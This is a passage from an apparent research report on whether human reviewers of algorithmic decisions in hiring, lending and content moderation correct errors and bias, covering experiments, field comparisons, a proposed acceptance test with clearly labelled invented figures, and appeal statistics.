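The candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in the files gave participants a reason to reject the advice. Using it to break a tie was reasonable from their point of view, because each saw only one severely biased set and nobody had told them about the bias. The professionals in Europe were warned and saw 12 pairs of applicants who differed in several ways, which may explain much of the difference between the experiments. The American result is a serious concern for shortlists of similar candidates, where bias in the software can decide who gets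 an interview, but it doesn't show that a recruiter would follow the software in rejecting a clearly better candidate.

### Better software and less careful reviewers

A reviewer has less reason to check software that is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model in which people check a recommendation only if the likely benefit exceeds the effort. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter thinks it is worth the effort only when the software has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. She accepts every recommendation from software that is right 85% of the time, so she is right 85% of the time, but if the software is right only 75% of the time, she checks everything and is always right. Real checks are less reliable, but reviewers have the same incentive to check less as the software improves.

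Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 applications for a software engineering job that depended on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no software. Others had software that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and he told them how accurate it was. The recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy.

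Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate made less accurate decisions than those whose software was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each application and more often accepted the recommendation automatically. This result came from the more experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker software's advice. When the software was perfect, they did worse than inexperienced colleagues because they overrode correct answers.

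Dell'Acqua didn't test bias either, but his result means that an update which makes the software more accurate can make the reviewers less careful, so an earlier test of the reviewers may no longer hold. This doesn't mean that employers should buy worse software. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether the human and the software together might do better if the human paid no attention, and an employer can only answer that by measuring the software alone as well.

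*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second gap was slightly larger in tasks that involved choosing between options, as hiring and lending do.

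Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. As software improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and adding a human reviewer will more often reduce accuracy.

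Newer results are more mixed. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases, groups that combined human and AI diagnoses beat all-human and all-AI groups because people and AI made different mistakes. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found that people who worked with AI produced 50% more advertisements each, with better text, than people who worked in pairs. Neither result transfers easily to a recruiter who checks a score, because the first study combined opinions instead of having a person approve or reject the AI's advice, and the second involved creative work.

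These averages also cover only accuracy, and a more accurate human-AI pair can still be more biased. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) measured both. Online workers read eight short biographies and picked the four that belonged to people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. Two models did the same task alone and also advised workers on it. The results below are averages over six occupations.

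| | Correct picks, alone | Correct picks, with a person |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | – |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% |
| Simpler word-counting model | 83% | 72% |

The neural network performed slightly better on its own but was less useful to workers, even though they saw its recommendations in the same format. Some models reduced the gap between men and women in the final picks, and others widened it. A vendor's test of the software alone would not have predicted either effect.

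### Control over the decision and control over the file

In all these experiments, the reviewer can read the original application, or at least the same facts that the software used. At work, reviewers often can no longer do this. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters used it to define a job's qualifications, write the criteria for scoring interviews and summarise what candidates had said. Yet they believed they had the final say over candidates, and many insisted that the AI made no decisions or did only minor tasks.

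Suppose the hospital's recruiter asks a language model to draft the requirements for a ward nurse, and the draft includes "continuous recent experience". She then reads every application herself, without seeing a score, and applies that requirement to reject a nurse who spent four years caring for a parent. An override rate wouldn't capture the model's influence on her decision, because the model made no recommendation for her to override.

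Many of the recruiters described pressure to use these tools from managers, from their own workload and from applicants who used AI themselves. Some reported losing skills, which Surati and colleagues found was worst among junior staff. A recruiter who has never written an interview summary may find it harder to notice what the software left out.

The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers approached 560 people to find most of their 22 participants, and people's memories of their own work are unreliable. But it does identify a gap in the experiments. A test of reviewers should give them the same summaries and criteria they will use at work, and someone else should check those against the original files.

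### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions has better experimental support than explaining the algorithm to them. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) describes an online experiment he ran with two colleagues, in which a biased algorithm advised participants. Explaining the algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias but didn't improve their decisions. Feedback improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions.

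Other evidence also suggests that explanations alone achieve little. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, or between those that did and didn't display the AI's confidence. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including the points that the generic software gave for being a man, but they still followed that software as often as the fair software.

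Feedback is hard to provide in hiring because recruiters rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Employers can instead train recruiters on old applications for which experts have agreed on the right answer. Walter cautions that feedback is most promising where the task, the software and the reviewer stay the same. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

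The evidence for bias training is much weaker than its publicity suggests. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before they screened résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with words for high or low status. Those who took it first chose Black candidates for high-status jobs 13% more often, and the University of Washington reported that "bias dropped 13%". Task order had a significant effect that varied with job status, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. Participants' test scores also didn't predict their decisions.

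The training would not necessarily correct the software's bias either, because it moved reviewers' choices away from stereotypes whichever group the AI favoured. If the AI already favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs, the training would widen the gap.

None of these experiments tested having reviewers judge an application before seeing its score. Wilson and colleagues had everyone begin without advice, but on different résumés from the ones they reviewed later. The medical study supports the idea indirectly, because human and AI errors can cancel out only if people reach their own view. Recruiters would still have to read every application, so an employer would want evidence from its own recruiters before using this design for thousands of applications.

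Careful review takes time, but none of these studies deliberately varied how much time reviewers had. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer with the weaker software and were more accurate, but they took the extra time because they trusted the software less. Giving the same extra time to recruiters who trust the software might make no difference.

Employers can measure reviewers' attention with hidden test cases, which are files with a known error mixed into the ordinary work. The unqualified candidate in the résumé experiment served this purpose. Participants selected him in 345 of 2,300 tasks (15%), although the AI never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues excluded those tasks, but they would be important to an employer because they show how often reviewers miss an obvious problem. Testing for automation bias would require the AI to recommend the unqualified candidate or reject an excellent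 one. It is still unclear whether reviewers become more careful when they know that such cases exist.

### Green's objection and the case for testing

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviews such policies and argues that they can do harm. He argues that they assume reviewers can reliably find the software's errors, which people mostly can't do. If reviewers can't find the errors, the policy doesn't protect anyone, but it makes the software easier to adopt because the agency can tell critics that a person always decides. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

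Suppose a city wants to use fraud software that wrongly flags one group twice as often as another. The council would probably refuse to approve the software on its own, but may vote in favour if a person reviews the flags. If that reviewer accepts 97% of them, almost all the harm remains.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval before launch.

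Walter replies that oversight is worth keeping where it works. He cites research in which people making real decisions overruled many erroneous recommendations, but he also cites judges who made outcomes worse by departing from an algorithm's advice. He would therefore have required a test for every high-risk use, comparing outcomes with and without human oversight. If people failed to prevent harm or introduced new bias, the organisation could not rely on them as a safeguard.

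Walter and Green both want evidence before launch, although Walter presents Green as someone who would abandon oversight altogether. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds that organisations should keep assessing human control after launch, because human control can make matters worse for the people affected.

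Green and Walter still disagree about what a good test result would justify. A test can show that caseworkers catch most of a fraud model's mistakes, but not that the city should be scoring welfare applicants at all. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients objected mainly to the scoring itself, and Green's demand for public approval addresses that objection. For a use that people already accept, such as sorting job applications, Walter's test is the more practical safeguard, provided that failing it has consequences.

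### An acceptance test for the person and the software together

The legal definitions of review mostly describe the reviewer's authority, training and information. An acceptance test should measure whether she corrects errors, and for whom. The main figures are:

correct override rate = wrong recommendations reversed ÷ all wrong recommendations

incorrect override rate = right recommendations reversed ÷ all right recommendations

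The tester calculates both for each group, and separately for rejections and approvals. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 old applications, 500 from men and 500 from women. Senior nurses who haven't seen the scores agree that 200 people in each group deserve an interview. Recruiters then review the software's recommendations under normal working conditions. The following results are invented.

| | Men | Women |
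|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections reversed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Wrongful approvals reversed | 12 of 30 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Correct approvals reversed | 4 of 180 (2%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| Correct rejections reversed | 8 of 270 (3%) | 3 of 285 (1%) |
| All overrides | 36 of 500 (7%) | 39 of 500 (8%) |
| Deserving applicants advanced by the software alone | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Deserving applicants advanced after review | 94.0% | 76.5% |

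Recruiters' review reduced the total number of errors from 115 to 94 but made the decisions more biased. The impact ratio for women fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and the gap between deserving men and deserving women grew from 15 to 17.5 percentage points. The overall override rates of 7% and 8% don't show this, because recruiters mostly overrode the AI to accept men and to reject women.

The hospital also needs to know how its recruiters would decide without the software. For each application, it can randomly choose which recruiters see the recommendation, so that some decide with it and others without it. If the recruiters alone show a gap of 20 points, the software has helped, but if their gap is only 5 points, the hospital would do better not to use it.

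Most of the effort in such a test goes into finding enough errors. If recruiters correctly override 60% of wrongful rejections for men and 45% for women, the hospital needs about 170 wrongful rejections from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If wrongful rejections made up 5% of the files, recruiters would have to read about 6,900 applications, which takes roughly 345 hours at three minutes each. The test must be larger if a few recruiters make most of the decisions, since their individual habits would dominate the result. The hospital could use fewer files by planting more errors, but recruiters who meet a mistake in every fifth application will be more suspicious than they would be at work.

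A smaller employer can start with errors that are easy to verify, such as a missing licence or a misread employment date, and report the rates with their margins of error. Lenders can use past loans with known outcomes, and platforms can use labelled posts. When the answer is a matter of judgement, several experts should label each case independently, because a single expert's prejudice would otherwise be treated as the correct answer.

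The hospital could then add three conditions to its acceptance criterion. The lower bound of the impact ratio must exceed 0.8 both for the software alone and for the decisions after review. Review must reduce the number of wrongful rejections in every group. The share of wrongful rejections that recruiters override must not differ between groups by more than a margin set in advance. If the recruiters fail, the hospital may change their training, time or instructions and test once more on new files, but it may not cite their review as a reason to accept software that failed its own test. A new model, a heavier caseload or a different team of recruiters would invalidate the pass.

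## Field comparisons of human, AI and combined decisions

Reviewers in laboratory studies judged invented applicants or old files, and nobody's job or loan depended on the result. Some companies have used more than one design (human, AI or combined) on real people, and their records show what happens when decisions have real consequences. But few of them assigned the designs at random, so the cases people handled often differ from those software handled.

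### Danish recruiters with and without recommendations

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, finds candidates for employers. For each vacancy, a recruiter usually contacts 15 to 25 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, software has recommended 100 candidates at the start of each search. Recruiters can assess these candidates and then search for more, or skip the list and search on their own.

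Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex never let the software contact anyone by itself, so Kaya and Bogers estimated whom it would have contacted. For each vacancy, they took its highest-ranked candidates, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted. Their fairness measure divides the share of available women contacted by the share of available men contacted, so it equals the impact ratio for women whenever women are selected at a lower rate than men. Available candidates are those whose CVs were online that month. Kaya and Bogers also calculated the measure for candidates whom recruiters viewed in a list of results and for those whose CVs recruiters clicked on. The table gives averages over the 27 months. The last two columns split the combined design into its two steps.

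| | Recruiters alone | Software alone | Combined | Combined: from the recommendations | Combined: from later searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 21,695 | 58,765 | 37,070 | 37,070 | 37,070 |
| All 100 recommended | – | 0.642 | 0.659 | – | – |
| Top recommendations | – | 0.699 | 0.710 | – | – |
| Viewed | 0.687 | – | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | – | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
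| Contacted | 0.813 | – | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |

Recruiters and software together came closest to equal treatment, with a ratio of 0.854. Recruiters alone reached 0.813, and the software alone would have failed the four-fifths rule at 0.699. The paper's text gives the gap between the first two as 0.063, but the figures in its table give 0.041. The ratio also rose at each step from viewing to contacting, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny.

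The combination's advantage came from the searches that recruiters ran after seeing the recommendations. The people they picked from the recommended list were less balanced than those whom other recruiters found without it. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations improved the later searches, but they could not establish how.

A simpler explanation is that the vacancies where recruiters used the list differed from those where they skipped it. Recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked. The software produced a list for every vacancy, so comparing its output across the two sets gives a rough check on whether they were alike. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. For the full lists, the same calculation gives 0.66 where recruiters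 used the list and 0.61 where they skipped it. The two sets therefore differed by 0.03 to 0.05 before recruiters contacted anyone, which is about as large as the combination's whole advantage over recruiters alone.

The comparison between the software and the recruiters who used it is more reliable because it covers the same vacancies. The recruiters raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.854. Even when they chose only from the software's list, they raised it to 0.791.

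These ratios don't show how much discrimination there was, because they compare women and men with any CV online, whether or not they were qualified for the job. If most vacancies were for electricians, a fair recruiter would contact more men. Kaya and Bogers also calculated the ratio within 87 job categories, and it favoured women in only 13. The ratio was 0.87 among nurses and midwives, 70.5% of whom were women, 0.59 among electricians, and 1.39 among executives and board members. But they did not compare the three designs within these categories.

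Jobindex had also removed names, photos and sex from the search results, so the finding may not hold for recruiters who can see them. Kaya and Bogers suggest, as one explanation, that recruiters may have been aiming for diverse shortlists. The removal makes this less likely, because recruiters would have had to guess each candidate's sex from the rest of the CV.

The ratio in the combined design rose over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to recruiters learning to work with the software. However, the ratio in the software's own lists for those vacancies also rose, although Jobindex never retrained the software. A change in the available candidates or jobs would explain both increases.

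Jobindex, where Kaya works, does not know whom employers hired, only that 15% of the contacted candidates responded positively. Vacancies with a higher ratio had very slightly more positive responses, so contacting more women did not appear to make results worse by that measure. But a candidate's interest in a job is weak evidence of how well she would do it.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

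Employers who know how their hires turned out have less reason to trust overrides. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced it at different times in different places, and managers could still hire whomever they wanted. The test itself helped, as workers hired with it stayed about 15% longer.

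Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who overruled the test most often made worse hires on average. They should have made better hires if they were overruling it because they had noticed something it missed, such as an applicant's enthusiasm at interview. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

Some of the overrides may still have been right, even if the same manager made more bad ones. The measure was how long hires stayed, so the results don't show that the overrides disadvantaged women or an ethnic group. But a company that counts overrides as proof of careful review would have given its highest ratings to the managers with the weakest results.

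### An AI that interviews and a person who decides

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment on job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company. The company randomly divided 67,056 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines into three groups, in which applicants spoke to a recruiter, spoke to an AI voice agent, or chose between the two. The AI followed the recruiters' question guide. A recruiter then reviewed each interview, together with a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to make an offer.

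| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Median time from application to interview | 0.51 days | 0.32 days |
| Median time from interview to offer | 2.58 days | 6.69 days |
| Survey respondents who reported sex discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

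For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 80 more people still in the job a month later. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the Jobindex comparison. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the people hired were no less productive.

One likely reason is that the AI asked more of the questions, covering a median of nine topics per interview compared with five for recruiters, who often ended interviews early. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher than their own, but gave those scores less weight and the language test more.

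However, the experiment changed two things at once. Human interviewers judged the applicants they had interviewed, but when the AI did the interview, a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant made the decision. Such a recruiter might have made more offers even if a colleague had done the interview. The company could separate the two effects by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

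The AI also did not save time overall. The times in the table are for people who applied remotely and went on to start work. The AI interviewed them sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide. The median time from application to first day was 22 days with the AI and 19 without, although that difference could be due to chance.

The figures on discrimination are encouraging but limited. They measure how applicants felt rather than whether men and women received offers at different rates. Only 14% of those invited to the survey completed it, and 22 people in the human group reported discrimination. Jabarian and Henkel also found that 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI. Those applicants had lower test scores on average, so a company that offers the choice can't fairly compare the two groups afterwards. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

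*Better Together* (2025) describes experiments in which recruiters received a report on an AI interview alongside the résumé. They picked candidates with weaker résumés but stronger skills, as assessed by the AI. That could help a nurse with a gap in her employment. But the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the people invited completed it. Those who didn't may include people with two jobs or small children.

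### Loan officers who can change the model's terms

Suppliers often lend to business customers by letting them pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 such suppliers, who lent to nearly 500,000 businesses. A scoring company's model recommended a credit limit for each customer to all the suppliers. A random half also received a slider that let them raise or lower the limit based on their own knowledge.

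The suppliers with the slider departed from the model more, and their customers later had better payment records and credit scores. The slider helped only with private firms that had no public accounts and no social media presence, about which the model had little data. It made no difference for other customers. Where suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on more risk and won more orders. By the model's standard that would have been a mistake, but the supplier may have thought the risk worth taking to win the business. Costello sits on the scoring company's advisory board.

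*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. For each application, a model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then talked with the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision, which could include changing the recommended terms.

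| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

Officers appear to have raised profit by 9%, mostly by lending more. As a share of the money lent, the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points. In 43% of loans, the officer's changes lowered profit. The model's profit is an estimate, since nobody made the loans it recommended. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on a smaller loan at a higher rate, which may not be true.

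They also found that an officer's effect on profit depended on the case. Profit was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher when the officer's notes mentioned facts that the model couldn't easily use, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit. It was 0.6 to 1.0 points lower when officers had a poor incentive, for example because they came from the borrower's home town or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

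A US experiment in car lending compared people with software that decided alone, which neither of these studies did. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, used 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to a human or an automated process. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit, and 6.8% fewer of them ended in default. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. Many organisations send their difficult cases to a person, which is the reverse of what this result would suggest.

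The car lender's result and the suppliers' result are compatible. Software is good at weighing the many figures in a complex car loan. An obscure private firm has few figures, so a supplier who has dealt with it for years has more information than the model does. Before a lender refers uncertain cases to its officers, it should check whether the officers can find out anything new about those cases.

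### Lending gaps between groups

Profit can rise while one group loses out, and few of the lending experiments measured this. Lu and Zhang measured it in *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment with an Asian microloan company. Loan evaluators made more accurate decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both extensive information on the borrower and an explanation of the model's recommendation. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators stop and reconsider. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) covers another of Lu's field experiments, in which disagreement with the model sometimes led to better results for both lenders and borrowers.

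Evidence on race comes from comparing US lenders rather than from experiments. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, lenders who dealt with applicants in person between 2009 and 2015 rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable other applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Minority borrowers still paid more at both kinds of lender, so automation seems to have removed the gap in approvals but not the gap in price.

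Human decisions may account for less of the gap than those figures suggest. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential mortgage records that included the recommendations of automated underwriting software, which isn't given the applicant's race. Differences in credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of the gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of it. Removing loan officers would therefore probably not close much of the gap, because most of it comes from applicants' finances, which the software also takes into account.

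### More automation at YouTube and less at Meta

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without a person checking them. By its own figures, it removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter and about 9 million a year earlier. It also restored about four times as many videos on appeal as in the previous quarter. Removals had not quite doubled, so the ratio of restored videos to removed videos roughly doubled. That September, YouTube said it was handing more of the work back to people.

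The missing reviewers were only one cause. YouTube had also decided to accept more mistakes to catch more violent extremism and content that endangers children, and removals in those areas more than tripled. A platform can make that choice with any mix of people and software. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, and people's viewing and uploading habits changed during lockdown.

In January 2025, by contrast, Meta limited proactive automated enforcement mainly to serious matters such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and began to rely on users' reports for lesser violations. It had estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals were mistakes. Meta reported about 1.6 billion removals across Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, down from nearly 2.4 billion in the previous quarter. It said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half.

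Fewer removals would have meant fewer mistakes even without better accuracy. For example, if 150 of every 1,000 removals had been wrong, and removals in the United States had fallen by a third, as they did worldwide, halving the mistakes would have left 75 in 667. The error rate would have fallen from 15% to 11%, a drop of about a quarter.

More harmful material also stayed up. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed both increases to people posting more of this content, and the rise in violent content also to its own effort to make fewer mistakes.

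These figures cannot isolate the effect of automation, because Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in the same month. Removing a post that insulted immigrants might have been correct in December but a mistake in February. Meta also began to require more confidence before its software removed a post and, in some cases, agreement from more reviewers. Neither company compared its mistakes across dialects or communities, so the changes don't show which level of automation is less biased.

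### Why results at work can differ from the laboratory's

Laboratory reviewers usually see the same file as the software, so they can correct it only by reasoning better from the same facts. Loan officers, by contrast, can ask a borrower about a lawsuit, and suppliers know which customers pay late every August. This extra information is probably the main reason some lenders gained from human discretion, while many experiments found that adding a person to good software made decisions worse. A recruiter who reads the same 1,000 forms as the software, without speaking to anyone, is more like a laboratory reviewer than the Chinese loan officer.

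People at work can also choose when to step in, but this helps only if they can tell when they know more than the software. Suppliers moved the slider most for the customers the model knew least about, where they had knowledge to add. The managers in the 15 service companies had the same freedom but used it badly.

That depends partly on the feedback decision-makers get, which differs between settings. Jobindex's recruiters see only whether candidates respond, while lenders see whether borrowers repay and managers see how long their hires stay. None of these studies varied feedback alone, so how much it contributes to the effect is unknown.

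Workload and pay can cancel out the advantages. The Chinese officers added less value at peak hours and around public holidays. In July 2024, their employer began to judge them explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, poor incentives did less damage and officers made better use of what they had learned from borrowers, but fatigue and distrust of the model did more harm. An experiment that pays people for accuracy over 20 minutes can't reproduce these pressures, so a test of reviewers should include a busy week.

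### Speed, accuracy, bias and who bears the errors

Each study measured only some of these, and often in different industries, so the table cannot rank the designs.

| Design | Speed | Accuracy | Gaps between groups | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | Limited by staff time | Less profit and more defaults on car loans | Ratio of 0.81 for women at Jobindex; more refusals of minority applicants for US loans | Applicants who meet a biased or tired officer |
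| Software decides alone | YouTube could remove more videos with fewer reviewers | Better on car loans, worse on YouTube | Estimated ratio of 0.70 at Jobindex; no racial gap in US loan approvals, but higher prices | Everyone whom the rule misjudges, especially those who don't appeal |
| Software recommends and a person decides | Half an hour per loan in China | Better where the person knew more, worse where managers overruled a hiring test | Ratio of 0.85 at Jobindex, partly or wholly because of the choice of vacancies | Applicants whom the person wrongly overrules, or fails to rescue |
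| AI interviews and a person decides | Earlier interviews, later decisions | More hires who stayed a month | Fewer reports of sex discrimination | Applicants whose interview fails |

An organisation's own accounts often leave out the people in the last column. In the PSG experiment, 7% of the AI interviews broke down for technical reasons, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. The company still benefited overall because the other interviews produced more hires, but this did not help applicants with a bad connection. PSG could offer these people an interview with a recruiter and then check whether some regions or age groups need one more often.

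The Chinese lender recovered nearly all its loans, so a bad lending decision barely affected its profits. When borrowers fell behind, its collectors could shame them into paying by contacting their relatives and business associates. An officer who approved too large a loan might therefore look successful in the data while the borrower's family bore the consequences.

A change in a platform's design can move errors from one group of people to another. After Meta's change, fewer users had harmless posts removed, but the targets of bullying had to see the abuse and report it themselves. Whether that was an improvement depends on how one weighs a wrongly removed joke against a threat that stays up for a day, and Meta's count of mistakes includes only wrongful removals.

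An organisation that already has recommendation software can run a better comparison than most of these. The hospital could extend its random test of recruiters from old files to live vacancies, and keep to the random choice even when a vacancy looks difficult. It could then compare the shortlists, the time taken, and how many of the nurses it hired were still there and doing well a year later. Senior nurses should also read a random sample of the rejected applications to look for good candidates.

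## What appeal records show

An organisation's reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that it changes, is easy to mistake for its error rate, the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 2% of the correct ones, which makes 20 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. A reviewer who makes no mistakes would reverse 20 of the 38 appealed decisions, or 53%, although only 10% of all the removals were wrong. The other 80 wrongful removals would stand because nobody appealed them.

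The reversal rate can also change while the software stays the same. If the platform simplifies its appeal form and 5% of the authors without a good case now appeal, the rate falls to 20 of 65, or 31%. If its reviewers miss half the errors in the appeals they review, the original 53% falls to 26%, which makes the platform's moderation look better even though only the appeal review has changed.

Auditors who compare groups by their appeals can even misidentify which group has more wrongful removals. Suppose the platform also removes 1,000 posts in a second dialect, 200 of them wrongly, but only 5% of the wronged authors appeal. If 2% of the others appeal as before, a reviewer who makes no mistakes reverses 10 of the 26 appealed decisions, or 38%. The second dialect has fewer reversals and a lower reversal rate than the first, even though its speakers have twice as many posts wrongly removed.

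### What a count of reversals can prove

Twenty reversals out of 1,000 removals do show that at least 2% of the removals were wrong. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) use this kind of minimum to check a platform against its own target. (They work for Meta and are a different team from the one that tested loan applications.) In their example, a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistakes. The check works without knowing who appealed, because errors that nobody contests can only add to the total.

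The check works only if the reviewers judged the same evidence under the same rules, and if every reversal belongs to one of the million removals. A low count of reversals proves nothing, and a platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their method can't measure discrimination and gives less protection to groups that appeal less.

The platform must also set its target in advance. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give indicators of accuracy and explain how they calculated them, but not to set such a target. Platforms can even define accuracy by their appeals. X has presented its numbers of appeals and successful appeals as its "possible rate of error". TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023 defined the error rate as the proportion of videos and ads reinstated after an appeal, and put it at about 6%. For the next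 quarter, TikTok counted decisions "overturned", without mentioning appeals, and reported 1.4%. The change in definition could account for the whole drop.

A sudden change in successful appeals is still a useful warning. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably begun to remove more harmless posts, though these figures can't show how many. Davy points out that platforms could estimate the number by having people check a random sample, and that large platforms already make such estimates for internal use.

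### What platforms report

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). Complaint outcomes are easier to compare for the second half of 2025, the first period for which the EU required a common reporting template. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles these outcomes from the largest platforms' reports. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39.1% of the original decisions, wholly or partly.

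| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |

YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers are stricter, or more of its users appeal without a good case. The last explanation has some support, since YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, and the threat of suspension may also deter people with a good case. SHEIN and Amazon mostly deal with sellers' products, and a seller who supplies a missing document may win an appeal against a removal that was correct at the time.

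Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes. Maynard's comparison leaves out the median time platforms take to decide complaints, which the Act also requires them to report.

TikTok's figures show how the check by Agarwal and colleagues might work, and why it needs care. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025 and stated that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", which implies an error rate of 2.4%. But 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints led to reversals. That is about 7.1 million reversals, equal to 6.4% of the removals. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, because users also complain about suspended accounts and rejected reports, and some reversals may concern removals from before July. TikTok could settle the question by publishing how many of those 112 million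 removals it later reversed.

Outsiders also can't reliably compare appeals of automated decisions with appeals of human ones. Research cited in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of full automation in their transparency reports but listed no fully automated actions in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

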